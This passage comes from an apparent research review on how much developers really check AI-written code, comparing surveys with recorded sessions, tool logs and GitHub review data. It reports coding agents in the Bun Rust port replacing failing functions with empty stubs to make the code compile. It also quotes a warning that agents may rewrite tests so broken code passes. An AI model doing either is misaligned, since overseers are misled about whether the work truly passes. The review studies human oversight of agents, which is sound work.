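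*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that METR's February 2026 follow-up found a much weaker effect on speed among newly recruited developers, but that METR warned of selection effects and called the result "very weak evidence". Selection could also distort findings about checking. One participant in the original trial said they would be unlikely to join another round because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. If the heaviest users stay away, a trial like this will mostly record developers who can comfortably work without the tools, and they may well read AI code more closely than those who stay away.

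### Accepting first and checking later

METR's survey question doesn't distinguish between reading code before accepting it and reading it afterwards. Mozannar and colleagues examined this distinction in their 2022 study of Copilot, when the tool only completed code. The 21 programmers each spent about 12 minutes on a set task, then labelled recordings of their own sessions. Verifying suggestions took up the most time, 22.4% of the average session, followed by writing new code at 14%.

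The 22.4% is more than twice METR's 9%, but the studies differ too much to show whether programmers became less careful between 2022 and 2025. Eleven of the 21 programmers in the earlier study had never used Copilot and had to get to know it. Their sessions consisted almost entirely of coding, whereas METR's recordings included reading documentation, managing versions of the code and sitting idle. They also labelled their own activity, and the label for verifying covered "actively thinking" about a suggestion as well as checking it. An outside viewer would have missed some of that thinking.

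In each of the 61 periods when the programmers put off verifying a suggestion, they meant to check it later. The next label partly shows whether they did. They went straight on to verifying 54% of the time, compared with about 8% if they had moved between the 12 activities at random. In the remaining cases they did something else next, and may have come back to the suggestion later or forgotten about it.

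Hindsight could have made the programmers look more consistent than they were. When they labelled a period as postponed checking, they had already seen the rest of the session and knew whether they had gone back to check. Someone who accepted a suggestion without thinking, then noticed a mistake in it, might sincerely remember meaning to check it later. Mozannar and colleagues also didn't ask the programmers how much they normally check, so the study can't show whether people who say they always check actually do.

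### Professionals working with agents

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers use coding agents for 45 minutes each on tasks the developers chose. The paper's main claim is that professionals don't "vibe code", which means trusting the AI without carefully reviewing what it writes, and that they "validate all agentic outputs".

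One of the 13 developers used the agent mainly to explain an unfamiliar codebase and had no agent-written code to verify. Of the other 12, nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made. The remaining three did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions, tried out the resulting program and stepped in when something looked wrong, for example by refusing to let the agent install extra software. The claim that all 12 validated the output is therefore true only if trying out the program counts as validation. All 12 would probably have said yes if a survey had asked whether they check AI-generated code, but only nine should have said yes if it had asked whether they read every line.

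Nine out of 12 is 75%, the same share as in METR's survey, but with so few people the match is a coincidence. The sessions do show that experienced developers can review everything an agent writes, at least for 45 minutes. They managed it partly by limiting how much the agent did at once. The agents carried out a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two developers had plans of 70 steps or more, and neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time.

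Familiarity with the task also seems to have mattered. The three who did not necessarily read the code were all working on unfamiliar tasks, while Huang and colleagues describe the nine careful reviewers as working within their own expertise. The same developer might therefore read every line for one task and none for another, and would have trouble giving a single accurate answer about how they usually check.

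The researchers also surveyed a separate group of 99 developers, whom they had found through AI-related projects on GitHub and contacted by email. In the rating question closest to checking, respondents reported how often they had felt they had to modify the agent's code, and the average answer was 3 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). That is a poor measure of checking, because a developer can read every line and change nothing, or notice a broken button and have the code rewritten without reading any of it. Some respondents described their checking in their own words, and one said they would "read every line of code before accepting". But nobody watched the survey respondents work, so the study can't show whether developers' answers match their behaviour.

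### Anthropic's engineers

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and compared what staff said with internal data on how they used Claude Code.

More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. But in the usage data, Claude Code completed about 20 actions before it needed human input in August, up from about 10 six months earlier. The share of its use spent implementing new features also rose, from 14% to 37%.

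Longer runs don't show that the engineers checked the agent's work less, even though they seemed to hand over more than they said. An engineer can let the agent take 20 actions in a row and then read everything it has done.

The survey question is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks people what percentage of their work they *could* fully delegate, which is a judgement about Claude's abilities and not a description of what they do. Anthropic notes that some respondents may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no verification at all, and others to mean only light oversight. A low answer is therefore compatible with very light checking. For example, an engineer who glances at most of Claude's code before merging it might count that as supervision and answer 10%, while another who does the same might count it as delegating and answer 80%.

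The interviews are more informative about how checking may change with experience. One engineer compared Claude Code to Google Maps, which they had at first used only for unfamiliar routes and now followed even on their daily commute, trusting it to have considered the options. They acknowledged checking less than before. Others reported that they regularly check Claude's output, particularly for complex or high-stakes work. The study's usage data don't include a record of which changes people opened and for how long, which would help show which approach is more typical.

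### Students who advised double-checking

*Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden. The students worked in teams of four to six and spent eight weeks building an app with features such as mood tracking and a step counter. They could use AI tools as they liked.

Several students wrote that AI tools make mistakes and that their output should be verified. One warned that "one has to be vigilant and always double check". But Ahmad also reports that students committed code that appeared to work without cross-checking it, and that the errors only showed up when the program ran. Ahmad calls this pattern "verification bypass" and partly blames it on a lack of knowledge. Students who use AI because they don't understand a subject will have trouble noticing its mistakes.

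The evidence for both the advice and the unchecked commits comes from the diaries, so it doesn't establish a reporting gap. The students who recommended double-checking may not be the ones who skipped it, and the paper doesn't report how many did either. In the diary extract that follows the claim about unchecked commits, a student gets a long, useless answer from ChatGPT and then solves the problem with help from teammates, so the extract isn't an example of an unchecked commit.

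The diaries suggest that some people do admit to accepting code they don't understand. One student wrote about struggling with even the simplest syntax when they had to change the code. Another described rewriting pieces of AI code and making sure they understood them before using them. Most of the teams kept their code on GitLab, a platform similar to GitHub, so researchers could in principle compare the diaries with each project's history. For instance, if a student wrote about rewriting the AI's code before using it, the history should show few large blocks of code added in a single commit.

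### The effect of being watched

People may check more carefully than usual when they know someone is watching. In METR's trial, the developers recorded their own screens, knew that the researchers might watch, and periodically received feedback from METR on their recordings. They earned $150 an hour, so they lost no money by reading slowly. The survey on how they had read the AI's code began with a request for their names. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the developers may have behaved differently because they knew they were being studied, and the exit interview guide included a question about how screen recording had affected the developers' work.

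The pressure to check code was probably stronger in the sessions that Huang and colleagues ran, where developers thought aloud on a video call while researchers asked about their workflow. A developer who accepted a change unread would have done so while the researchers watched, and might have had to explain why. Participants also chose which task to show, and were unlikely to choose one where they usually accept changes without reading them.

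Studies can also make people check less than they normally would. The programmers in Mozannar's study spent at most about 20 minutes on set exercises, writing code that no customer would depend on and their employer wouldn't have to maintain. They heard about the activity labels only after they had finished coding, so they had less opportunity to verify just for show. By contrast, METR's developers were writing code for projects they cared about, and most expected another developer to review it.

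How being watched affects the gap between reported and actual checking depends on which work the survey question covers. METR asked developers how they had read AI code "during this study", so their answers and the recordings covered the same work. If being recorded made them more careful, truthful answers would reflect that extra care, and the comparison would still be fair. But neither figure would then represent how they work when nobody is recording.

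If researchers ask developers about their normal habits but observe them in a session set up for the study, they can miss some or all of the gap between what developers say and what they do in everyday work. Suppose Ruth says she reviews every AI-written change. She reads eight out of 20 when she works alone, but 14 out of 20 with a researcher on the call. The researcher would measure a gap of six changes instead of 12.

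None of these studies measured how much being watched changed developers' behavior. Researchers could estimate this by having the editor log which changes developers open, with their consent, over several months, and recording their screens in only some of those weeks. If developers opened more of the AI's changes in the recorded weeks, the difference would give a rough estimate of the effect. They would still know about the logging, but after the first few weeks they would probably think about it less than they would about a researcher on a video call.

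## What tool logs and code repositories record

Coding tools and hosting platforms collect data from thousands of developers over months, without a researcher watching. Their records therefore show ordinary work better than recorded sessions do, though they capture almost none of the reading developers do. Each stage of the work leaves a different record, so a check missing from one record may have happened at another stage.

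### Approving what the agent does

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 97% in a later figure. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that developers approve prompts carelessly. If two prompts in every hundred should be refused, a developer who reads each one carefully will approve 98. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't prove growing carelessness either, because the users, the models and the commands they ran had all changed.

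The rate also leaves out actions that ran without an approval prompt. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Anthropic paid for a test of whether people read the prompts. A research vendor had 1,053 professional testers work with the agent, and partway through each session it swapped one prompt for an obviously dangerous command that the tester should have refused. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% of testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

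This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, though it probably exaggerates the problem. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a deleted database would have done them no harm. Anthropic also published the result to argue for auto mode. Its own data show that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of them have presumably just changed their minds, but that rate is too high for people who approve everything by reflex.

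### Letting the agent run

Users can also let Claude Code act without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by their number of past sessions. Those with fewer than 50 had all actions approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and at 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, and users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

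Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the change, stressing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without interruption.

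Some of the rise probably comes from turning the prompts off, because users can then no longer refuse a bad action and have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so the comparison is partly between different kinds of people.

Many interruptions aren't checks. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone.

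Anthropic's own staff intervened less often, falling from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months. Staff may have been watching as closely as before, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes gives them fewer reasons to step in.

Approvals and interruptions don't show whether anyone read the code afterwards, so a developer who never read it can appear to have supervised the agent more closely than one who did. Suppose Ruth switches off the prompts, lets Claude Code write the late-fee change while she is at lunch, and reads the whole diff before she commits it. Her log contains no approvals or interruptions. Her colleague Tom never opens the diff, but his log contains 30 approvals, each given within a second of the prompt.

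In Anthropic's auto mode, edits to files inside the project folder skip the automated safety check, partly because developers can review them later through version control. The company also warns that agents other firms have built on its models may look unsupervised in its data even when people review their work later.

### Merges without any review

Code hosting platforms record who reviews a pull request, what they write and when somebody merges it. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) used such records to compare the two quarters when each team used AI least with the two when it used AI most. It found that 31.3% more pull requests merged without review by a person or an AI agent in the quarters of highest use. Faros runs a platform that gathers data from companies' engineering systems, and it analysed about two years of records from 22,000 developers.

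The 31.3% is a relative increase, so the change in percentage points depends on the starting level. A team that merged 10% of its pull requests without review would now merge 13% without review, while a team that started at 40% would now be at 53%. It is also unclear from the wording whether Faros compared the share of unreviewed merges or their number. Merges per developer rose by 16.2% in the same comparison. If the 31.3% refers to the number, about half of the increase comes from the larger volume, and the share rose by only about 13%, for example from 10% to 11.3%.

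The figure covers all pull requests, regardless of how much of the code AI wrote, so it doesn't show that developers review AI-written code less than other code. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests by themselves. The quarters when a team used AI most will also usually be its most recent, so the result also reflects anything else that changed at the company over that time, such as layoffs or tighter deadlines.

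The loss of human review could be larger than 31.3%, though, because Faros counts an AI agent's review as a review. Agents reviewed 25% of pull requests in this dataset, up from none in the previous one.

The report also found that comments per pull request rose by 25% and the median time in review rose by 441.5%, but neither increase necessarily means that reviewers are working harder. Faros concedes that AI reviewers, which tend to be wordy, may account for some of the comments, and a change can be in review for days without anybody looking at it.

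Faros argues that its data are more reliable than surveys because "perception lags reality, while telemetry does not". That is a fair argument for counting merges but a less convincing one for measuring checking, because a developer who reads every line on her own machine, opens a pull request and merges it herself appears in the data as an unreviewed merge.

### How one company's reviewers coped

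*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses much more detailed data from a single mid-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests with AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

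Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Silent approvals, in which a person approves the change without comment, stayed at around half.

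Applying those shares to the growth in volume gives rough totals. The table starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People at the company commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the increase in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout. Reviewers seem to have kept doing the same amount of visible reviewing, and the additional code got a silent approval or no human review.

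A silent approval is hard to interpret. The reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to object to, settled the design with the author beforehand, or approved the change without looking at it. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled while commented reviews stayed flat. This fits with reviewers having less time for each change, but He and colleagues had no record of how long anyone spent reading.

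A merge without human review also does not mean that a developer broke the rules. Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so engineers whose changes took that route did not skip any step the company required.

The researchers also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were no less likely to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests after the 2025 target, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge or rejection. So there is no sign that reviewers checked AI-authored changes less carefully than others. But human review became rarer across the company, and by the end there were few unlabelled pull requests left for comparison.

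Quality did not obviously collapse with less human review. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. But counting reverts misses bugs that nobody has noticed and bugs that developers fix without undoing the whole change. The company was also an unusually keen user of AI and set no limit on what its developers could spend on the tools, so review may have changed less at more cautious firms.

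In its earlier records, from before AI wrote most of the code, about 61% of pull requests already had no written comment from a human reviewer. That figure includes pull requests that were approved without comment and those that no human reviewed.

### Agents' code on public GitHub

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) contains the best comparison between AI-written and other code. It covers 2,135 public repositories belonging to AI developers and to larger organisations with notable AI projects. A pull request counted as AI-written if it carried a trace such as a "Generated with Claude Code" footer or came from an agent's own account, and as reviewed if someone other than its author left a formal review within eight weeks.

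In June 2026, people had reviewed 71.2% of merged pull requests with a detected AI trace and 78.8% of those without one. In early 2024, before the agents that this method can detect were in use, the share was 77% to 78%, so review of pull requests without a detected AI trace had hardly changed.

The first set of figures counts every pull request equally, so a few very busy projects can dominate it. When Bodkin and colleagues instead averaged across projects, giving more weight to those with more core contributors, the gap disappeared, with shares of 78.1% for AI pull requests and 78.2% for the rest. The most likely explanation is that some projects merge many AI pull requests and review few of them, while a typical project treats both kinds alike.

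The steepest fall was among 42 accounts that merged 300 or more pull requests in at least one quarter, which the researchers kept separate from both groups. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and 19.8% in June 2026. Across all groups, the share that people reviewed fell from 76% to 68%, mostly because of these accounts, whose share of all merges had grown. The researchers did not establish how much of the code AI had written. Part of the change reflects which projects were in the sample, since people still reviewed 43.6% of these accounts' pull requests in repositories that were active throughout.

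Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024, reviewed pull requests had about four inline comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, those without an AI trace had 1.8 and those with one had 1.4. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that reviewers are paying less attention.

The study's monthly totals show that much of that drop comes from larger pull requests. The average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600 for those without an AI trace and 770 for those with one. Comments *per pull request* fell by only about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.1, and the June figure is almost the same for both kinds. The line counts include generated files and copies of other people's code, which reviewers often have little reason to read. Still, a reviewer who leaves as many comments on a 770-line change as on a 600-line one is probably looking at each line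 a little less.

All these comparisons probably understate the difference between AI-written and human-written code, because any AI-written code the researchers missed is in the comparison group. They found AI traces in about 17% of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026, which they call a minimum. Some tools leave no trace by default, and squash merging, a common method that combines all of a change's commits into one, can erase the traces that other tools leave.

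Other studies of public code suggest lighter review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that a person and an AI had written together closed without explicit review. However, closed pull requests include not only merged ones but also some that were abandoned before anyone had reason to review them. Contributors from outside a project's core got such work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, while the reverse was true of purely human work. That is worrying because outsiders are less likely to know what a change might break.

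Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a web page that tracks agents on public GitHub, covers repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars (user bookmarks). It reports that 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests merged between early May and early June 2026 had no human reviewer, compared with 54.5% of 268 from mid-July to mid-August. With samples this small, a few busy repositories could account for the increase. Many projects with as few as ten stars also have only one active maintainer and nobody else to ask for a review, which is rarely true of a company's billing software.

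The earlier page also gives review rates for each agent. People reviewed 78.3% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests but 33.3% of Claude Code's. Copilot's users may be more careful, or the difference could come from whose name is on the pull request. When Copilot opens one under its own account, GitHub can record the prompting developer's check of the code as a human review. A developer who runs Claude Code on her own machine often opens the pull request under her own name, and GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so her check may not be recorded as a review even if she read the code just as closely.

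Median merge times have a similar weakness, because the developer may have finished reading the code before opening the pull request. Amplifying reports medians of 25 minutes for Claude Code's pull requests and 11 minutes for those from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Self-merging, where the author of a pull request also merges it, is common in public code generally. *Analysis of 802,979 GitHub pull requests reveals self-merge rates hit 71%* treats this as a failure of review. The paper reads like a press release, and even if the figure is right, it's a poor measure of whether code was reviewed, because in many teams a colleague approves the change and the author then merges it.

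The table shows the main comparisons. Each figure is the share of pull requests that did not get the kind of review named in the second column.

| Source | What is missing | AI-written code | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* | Any review comment | About 50% | 37.9% of people's pull requests |
| Bodkin and colleagues, every pull request equal | Formal review by another person | 28.8% | 21.2% without an AI trace |
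| Bodkin and colleagues, weighted by contributors | Formal review by another person | 21.9% | 21.8% without an AI trace |
| He and colleagues | Any human review | 32% of all pull requests, by then about 90% AI-labelled | 11% before most carried the label |
| Amplifying, July to August 2026 | A human reviewer | 54.5% | None |

Every row except the first and last covers merged code from established organisations, or something close to that. In those rows, the large majority of pull requests still get at least a click from another person.

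LinearB, which sells engineering analytics, found that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human-written ones (Lines, *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*). Its *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. Reviewers may be turning down a lot of AI-written code, which would also count against the idea that they approve whatever AI writes. But developers can also ask an agent for several versions of a change and discard all but one, which would lower the merge rate without involving a reviewer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled pull requests merged about as often as others.

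### Which survey answers the records can contradict

Repository records are most useful for checking claims about peer review, such as the claim by 82% of LeadDev's respondents that people manually review most or all AI-generated code. At the company in He's study, 32% of pull requests had no human review in April 2026, so "all" would have been wrong, but "most" would have been right if silent approvals count as reviews. For the maintainers in Amplifying's summer sample as a group, even "most" would have been wrong, although nobody asked them the question.

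In Sonar's survey, 48% completely agreed that they always check AI-generated code before committing it. The records are much weaker evidence against this answer. Developers make these checks on their own machines, so an unreviewed merge doesn't contradict it. A tool log sometimes could contradict it. If an agent writes 300 lines and commits them a few seconds later in the same turn, the developer can't have read them first. Anthropic could probably count how often that happens in Claude Code, but its published figures don't include it.

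| Survey answer | Could these records contradict it? |
|---|---|
| "People review all AI-written code here" | Yes, if pull requests merge without a human review and no reviewing happens elsewhere |
| "People review most of it" | Yes, if the unreviewed share is over half |
| "My team uses manual review" | Only if the team has no human reviews at all |
| "I always check before committing" | Only where the timing leaves no room for a check |
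| "I read every line" | Only where the timing leaves too little room for reading |
| "I spend more time reviewing than I used to" | No, because time in review includes waiting |
| "I don't fully trust AI-generated code" | No, because people approve code they have doubts about, and check code they trust |

Even a "yes" in the table requires records from the same workplace as the answer. He and colleagues came closest to having data on both what developers say and what they do. Using only the company's records, they could follow each developer's use of AI tools, pull requests and reviews month by month, but they did not ask the developers how much they check.

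## Why developers who distrust AI code may check only some of it

A developer can truthfully say that they distrust AI-generated code and that they check only part of it, because distrust is about AI code in general and they decide whether to check each change separately. Suppose Ruth believes that one in 20 AI-written changes contains a defect, which would put her among Sonar's 96%. She also believes that the other 19 are fine, and the one defect might hardly matter, so she still has to decide which changes are worth her time to check.

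### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a change has a defect, L the loss if the defect ships, q the chance that a check finds it, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, Ruth pays c and still loses p × (1 − q) × L on average, because she will miss some defects. A check therefore pays when

p × L × q > c

Suppose the late-fee change has a 5% chance of containing a defect that would take 10 hours of work to deal with after release, and Ruth's check has a 60% chance of finding it. The check would then save an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.3 hours, which justifies spending up to 18 minutes on it. If Ruth would do only a fifth of that work, because colleagues deal with the complaints and correct the invoices, the check saves her only 3.6 minutes of her own time, though her employer would still want her to spend up to 18 minutes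 on it.

The table applies the rule to other invented cases.

| Change | p | L | q | Checking justified if Ruth bears the whole loss | If she bears a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a button | 5% | 30 minutes | 0.6 | 54 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Late-fee rule | 5% | 10 hours | 0.6 | 18 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Late-fee rule, in a language Ruth barely knows | 5% | 10 hours | 0.1 | 3 minutes | 36 seconds |
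| Storage of card details | 5% | 200 hours | 0.6 | 6 hours | 72 minutes |

Ruth distrusts all four changes equally, since p is always 5%, but the time she can justify spending on checks ranges from under a minute to six hours. In the third row, she has little reason to read the code herself because she would probably miss a defect. She would do better to ask somebody who knows the language.

The rule gives the maximum time worth spending on a check, but a shorter check may save more time overall. Suppose a two-minute glance at the late-fee change would catch 30% of defects and a 15-minute reading would catch 60%. The reading would prevent 18 minutes of expected loss, for a net gain of three minutes, while the glance would prevent nine, for a net gain of seven.

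### Effort, deadlines and who pays

Developers rarely know p or q for a particular change, so the rule can only predict tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite research from other fields that supports one of these tendencies, showing that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort.

AI-generated code can be hard to check. In Sonar's survey, 38% said it takes more effort to review than a colleague's code. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 55% had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes across several files. About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible, which lowers q and raises c. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* add that reviewers have to work out what the code is meant to do, because there is no human author to ask.

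The volume of AI-generated code makes it harder to check all of it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who went from committing a few hundred lines a week to committing between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. At five seconds a line, reading all of that code would take 14 to 28 hours a week.

A deadline makes checking harder to justify, even if the reading takes no longer, because Ruth has to put off something more urgent. Half of Wu's respondents agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, but the correlation was weak (0.21), and it doesn't show that pressure caused the approvals.

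Developers can also leave the checking to somebody else. If Ruth opens a pull request without reading it, she saves time, but Tom, her reviewer, has to do the first careful reading. Reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported that AI-authored pull requests had increased how much they have to review. Developers who skip the checking may still bear some of the consequences, and 46% of Wu's respondents worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

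### Checking according to risk

Because the stakes vary so much, some engineers recommend checking selectively as a policy. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani recommends matching the review to a change's "blast radius", meaning the harm if it fails, while also considering how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. He would give a configuration change an automated style check and a glance. A change to payments would get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a review by the person responsible for that system.

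Osmani gives the example of Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans before the agents start and uses an automated gate to check their work before it merges. Osmani finds this reasonable for someone without a large team or a decade-old system, but warns against copying it in a team that serves many users.

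*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that guidelines from two other organisations, OWASP (which works on software security) and Debian (which produces a version of Linux), require human review of every pull request. Reviewing every change takes longer than reviewing a selection, but it doesn't depend on developers correctly judging which changes are risky.

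They may well misjudge this. Osmani himself writes that when a hobby project gains users, its developers rarely notice at the time that the stakes have risen, and keep their old habits for months. The size of a change can also mislead them. The late-fee change might be only three lines long, but a mistake in it could overcharge every customer whose payment falls due on a holiday.

Wu's survey gives mixed evidence on whether developers check more in practice when the risk is higher. Half of the respondents required extra human review for high-risk changes, and 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. When agents asked for permission, 21% often let them read secrets or other sensitive files without reviewing the request closely, and 36% often did the same for access to the internet and outside services.

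But the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, said they approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other respondents did. Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

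These answers are about actions rather than code, and developers can reasonably approve a familiar, harmless command without studying it. Still, the answers don't fit well with the idea that developers check most where failure would do the most harm. Careful code reviewers were not clearly stricter about actions than other respondents. Of the careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

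### Testing instead of reading

Developers with good tests can also check code without reading much of it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs that has over 22 million downloads a month. He wanted to move its 535,496 lines of Zig code to Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. He used Claude agents, about 64 at a time at the peak, and was the only engineer supervising them. He went from the first file to a merged Rust version in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he has a conflict of interest.

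He could not have read all the new code in those 11 days. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take 280 hours to read at one second a line, and 11 days have only 264 hours. The table shows what he relied on instead.

| What needed checking | How Sumner checked it |
|---|---|
| The rules for translating Zig into Rust | He worked them out with Claude, had AI reviewers look for faults, and read them over himself |
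| The method | Agents translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448 |
| Each change | Two separate Claude reviewers saw only the diff, with instructions to assume that the code was wrong |
| Whether the code compiled | Agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors |
| Whether Bun still behaved as before | The existing tests, over 60,000 of them on Linux, passed on six platforms, and he confirmed that they were really running |
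| Whether the process was working | He monitored the agents' output, checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and read "a lot of the code" beside the original |

The tests could replace so much code reading because Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, rather than in Zig. The same tests could run on both versions, with the old version's behavior as the standard for the new one. Sumner still had to watch the agents. When he told them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

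By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed, and counted 128 older bugs that it had removed. In one of the 19, a placeholder number left in a single line cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. All the tests had passed, and a reviewer who sorted changes by risk might well have skipped that line too. The count of faults is also early, because it predates the general release, which Sumner's team announced on 20 August in *Bun 1.4* (2026), although Anthropic's Claude Code had been running on the port since June.

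In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks why anyone should trust tests to catch bugs in a million lines of unreviewed code when the same tests had failed to catch the bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig. Kelley is openly hostile to Sumner, but his objection is a good one, because passing tests only show that the two versions behave alike in the cases tested. It is weaker for memory errors, many of which the Rust compiler now catches, although about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler's guarantees are weaker. "Unreviewed" is also too strong if Sumner's account is right, though AI did most of the reviewing.

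Few projects could repeat this. Gergely concludes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that it takes an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. A new feature has no older version to compare it with, so somebody has to decide what results Ruth's late-fee tests should check for. Osmani also warns that an agent may break something and then rewrite the test so that the broken behaviour passes, so he advises developers to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code.

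A survey could easily misclassify a developer who works this way. Sumner took precautions, but the agents made up to 695 commits in an hour, so to answer accurately he would have had to disagree with Sonar's statement about always checking before committing.

### Leaving the check to someone else

On a team, the author, a colleague and an AI reviewer may all check the same change, and each person has less reason to look closely if they expect the others to do so. Suppose Ruth knows that Tom will catch 60% of the defects in the late-fee change. The expected loss before her own check falls from 30 minutes to 12, so her check is worth 7.2 minutes instead of 18. Tom can make the same calculation about Ruth. If each checks quickly because they expect the other to be thorough, the change gets only two quick checks.

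There is some evidence that peer reviewers leave work to each other. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports on changes at Meta that developers had assigned to a whole group, so each member could assume someone else would review them. The researchers had the system also assign one person, chosen at random from its top three recommendations, and found that this reduced the problem. However, they were trying to get changes reviewed faster, so the result doesn't show that anyone read the code more carefully. The study also predates coding agents.

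The evidence that developers leave checks to reviewers is weaker. When Wu and colleagues asked how people review agent-written code, most did not report handing the review off. 56% said they inspected diffs, while 21% said they relied on another developer and 12% on another AI tool.

Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied what happened after GitHub introduced its Copilot reviewer in 2025. Projects that adopted it received many more pull requests at first. This would fit contributors taking less care because an AI would check their code, but they may simply have liked the quick feedback. Over time, people submitted fewer, while automated accounts kept submitting more. Most of those accounts followed fixed rules and were not AI agents, so the study provides little evidence about how closely people check an agent's code.

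It is also unclear whether AI review leads people to review less code themselves. At the company studied by He and colleagues, human review became rarer as AI review spread, but the number of pull requests was also growing much faster than the number of reviewers, which alone could explain the fall. AI can also review changes that nobody was reading closely before. Osmani reports that Anthropic's tool raised the share of the company's pull requests that get a substantive review from 16% to 54%.

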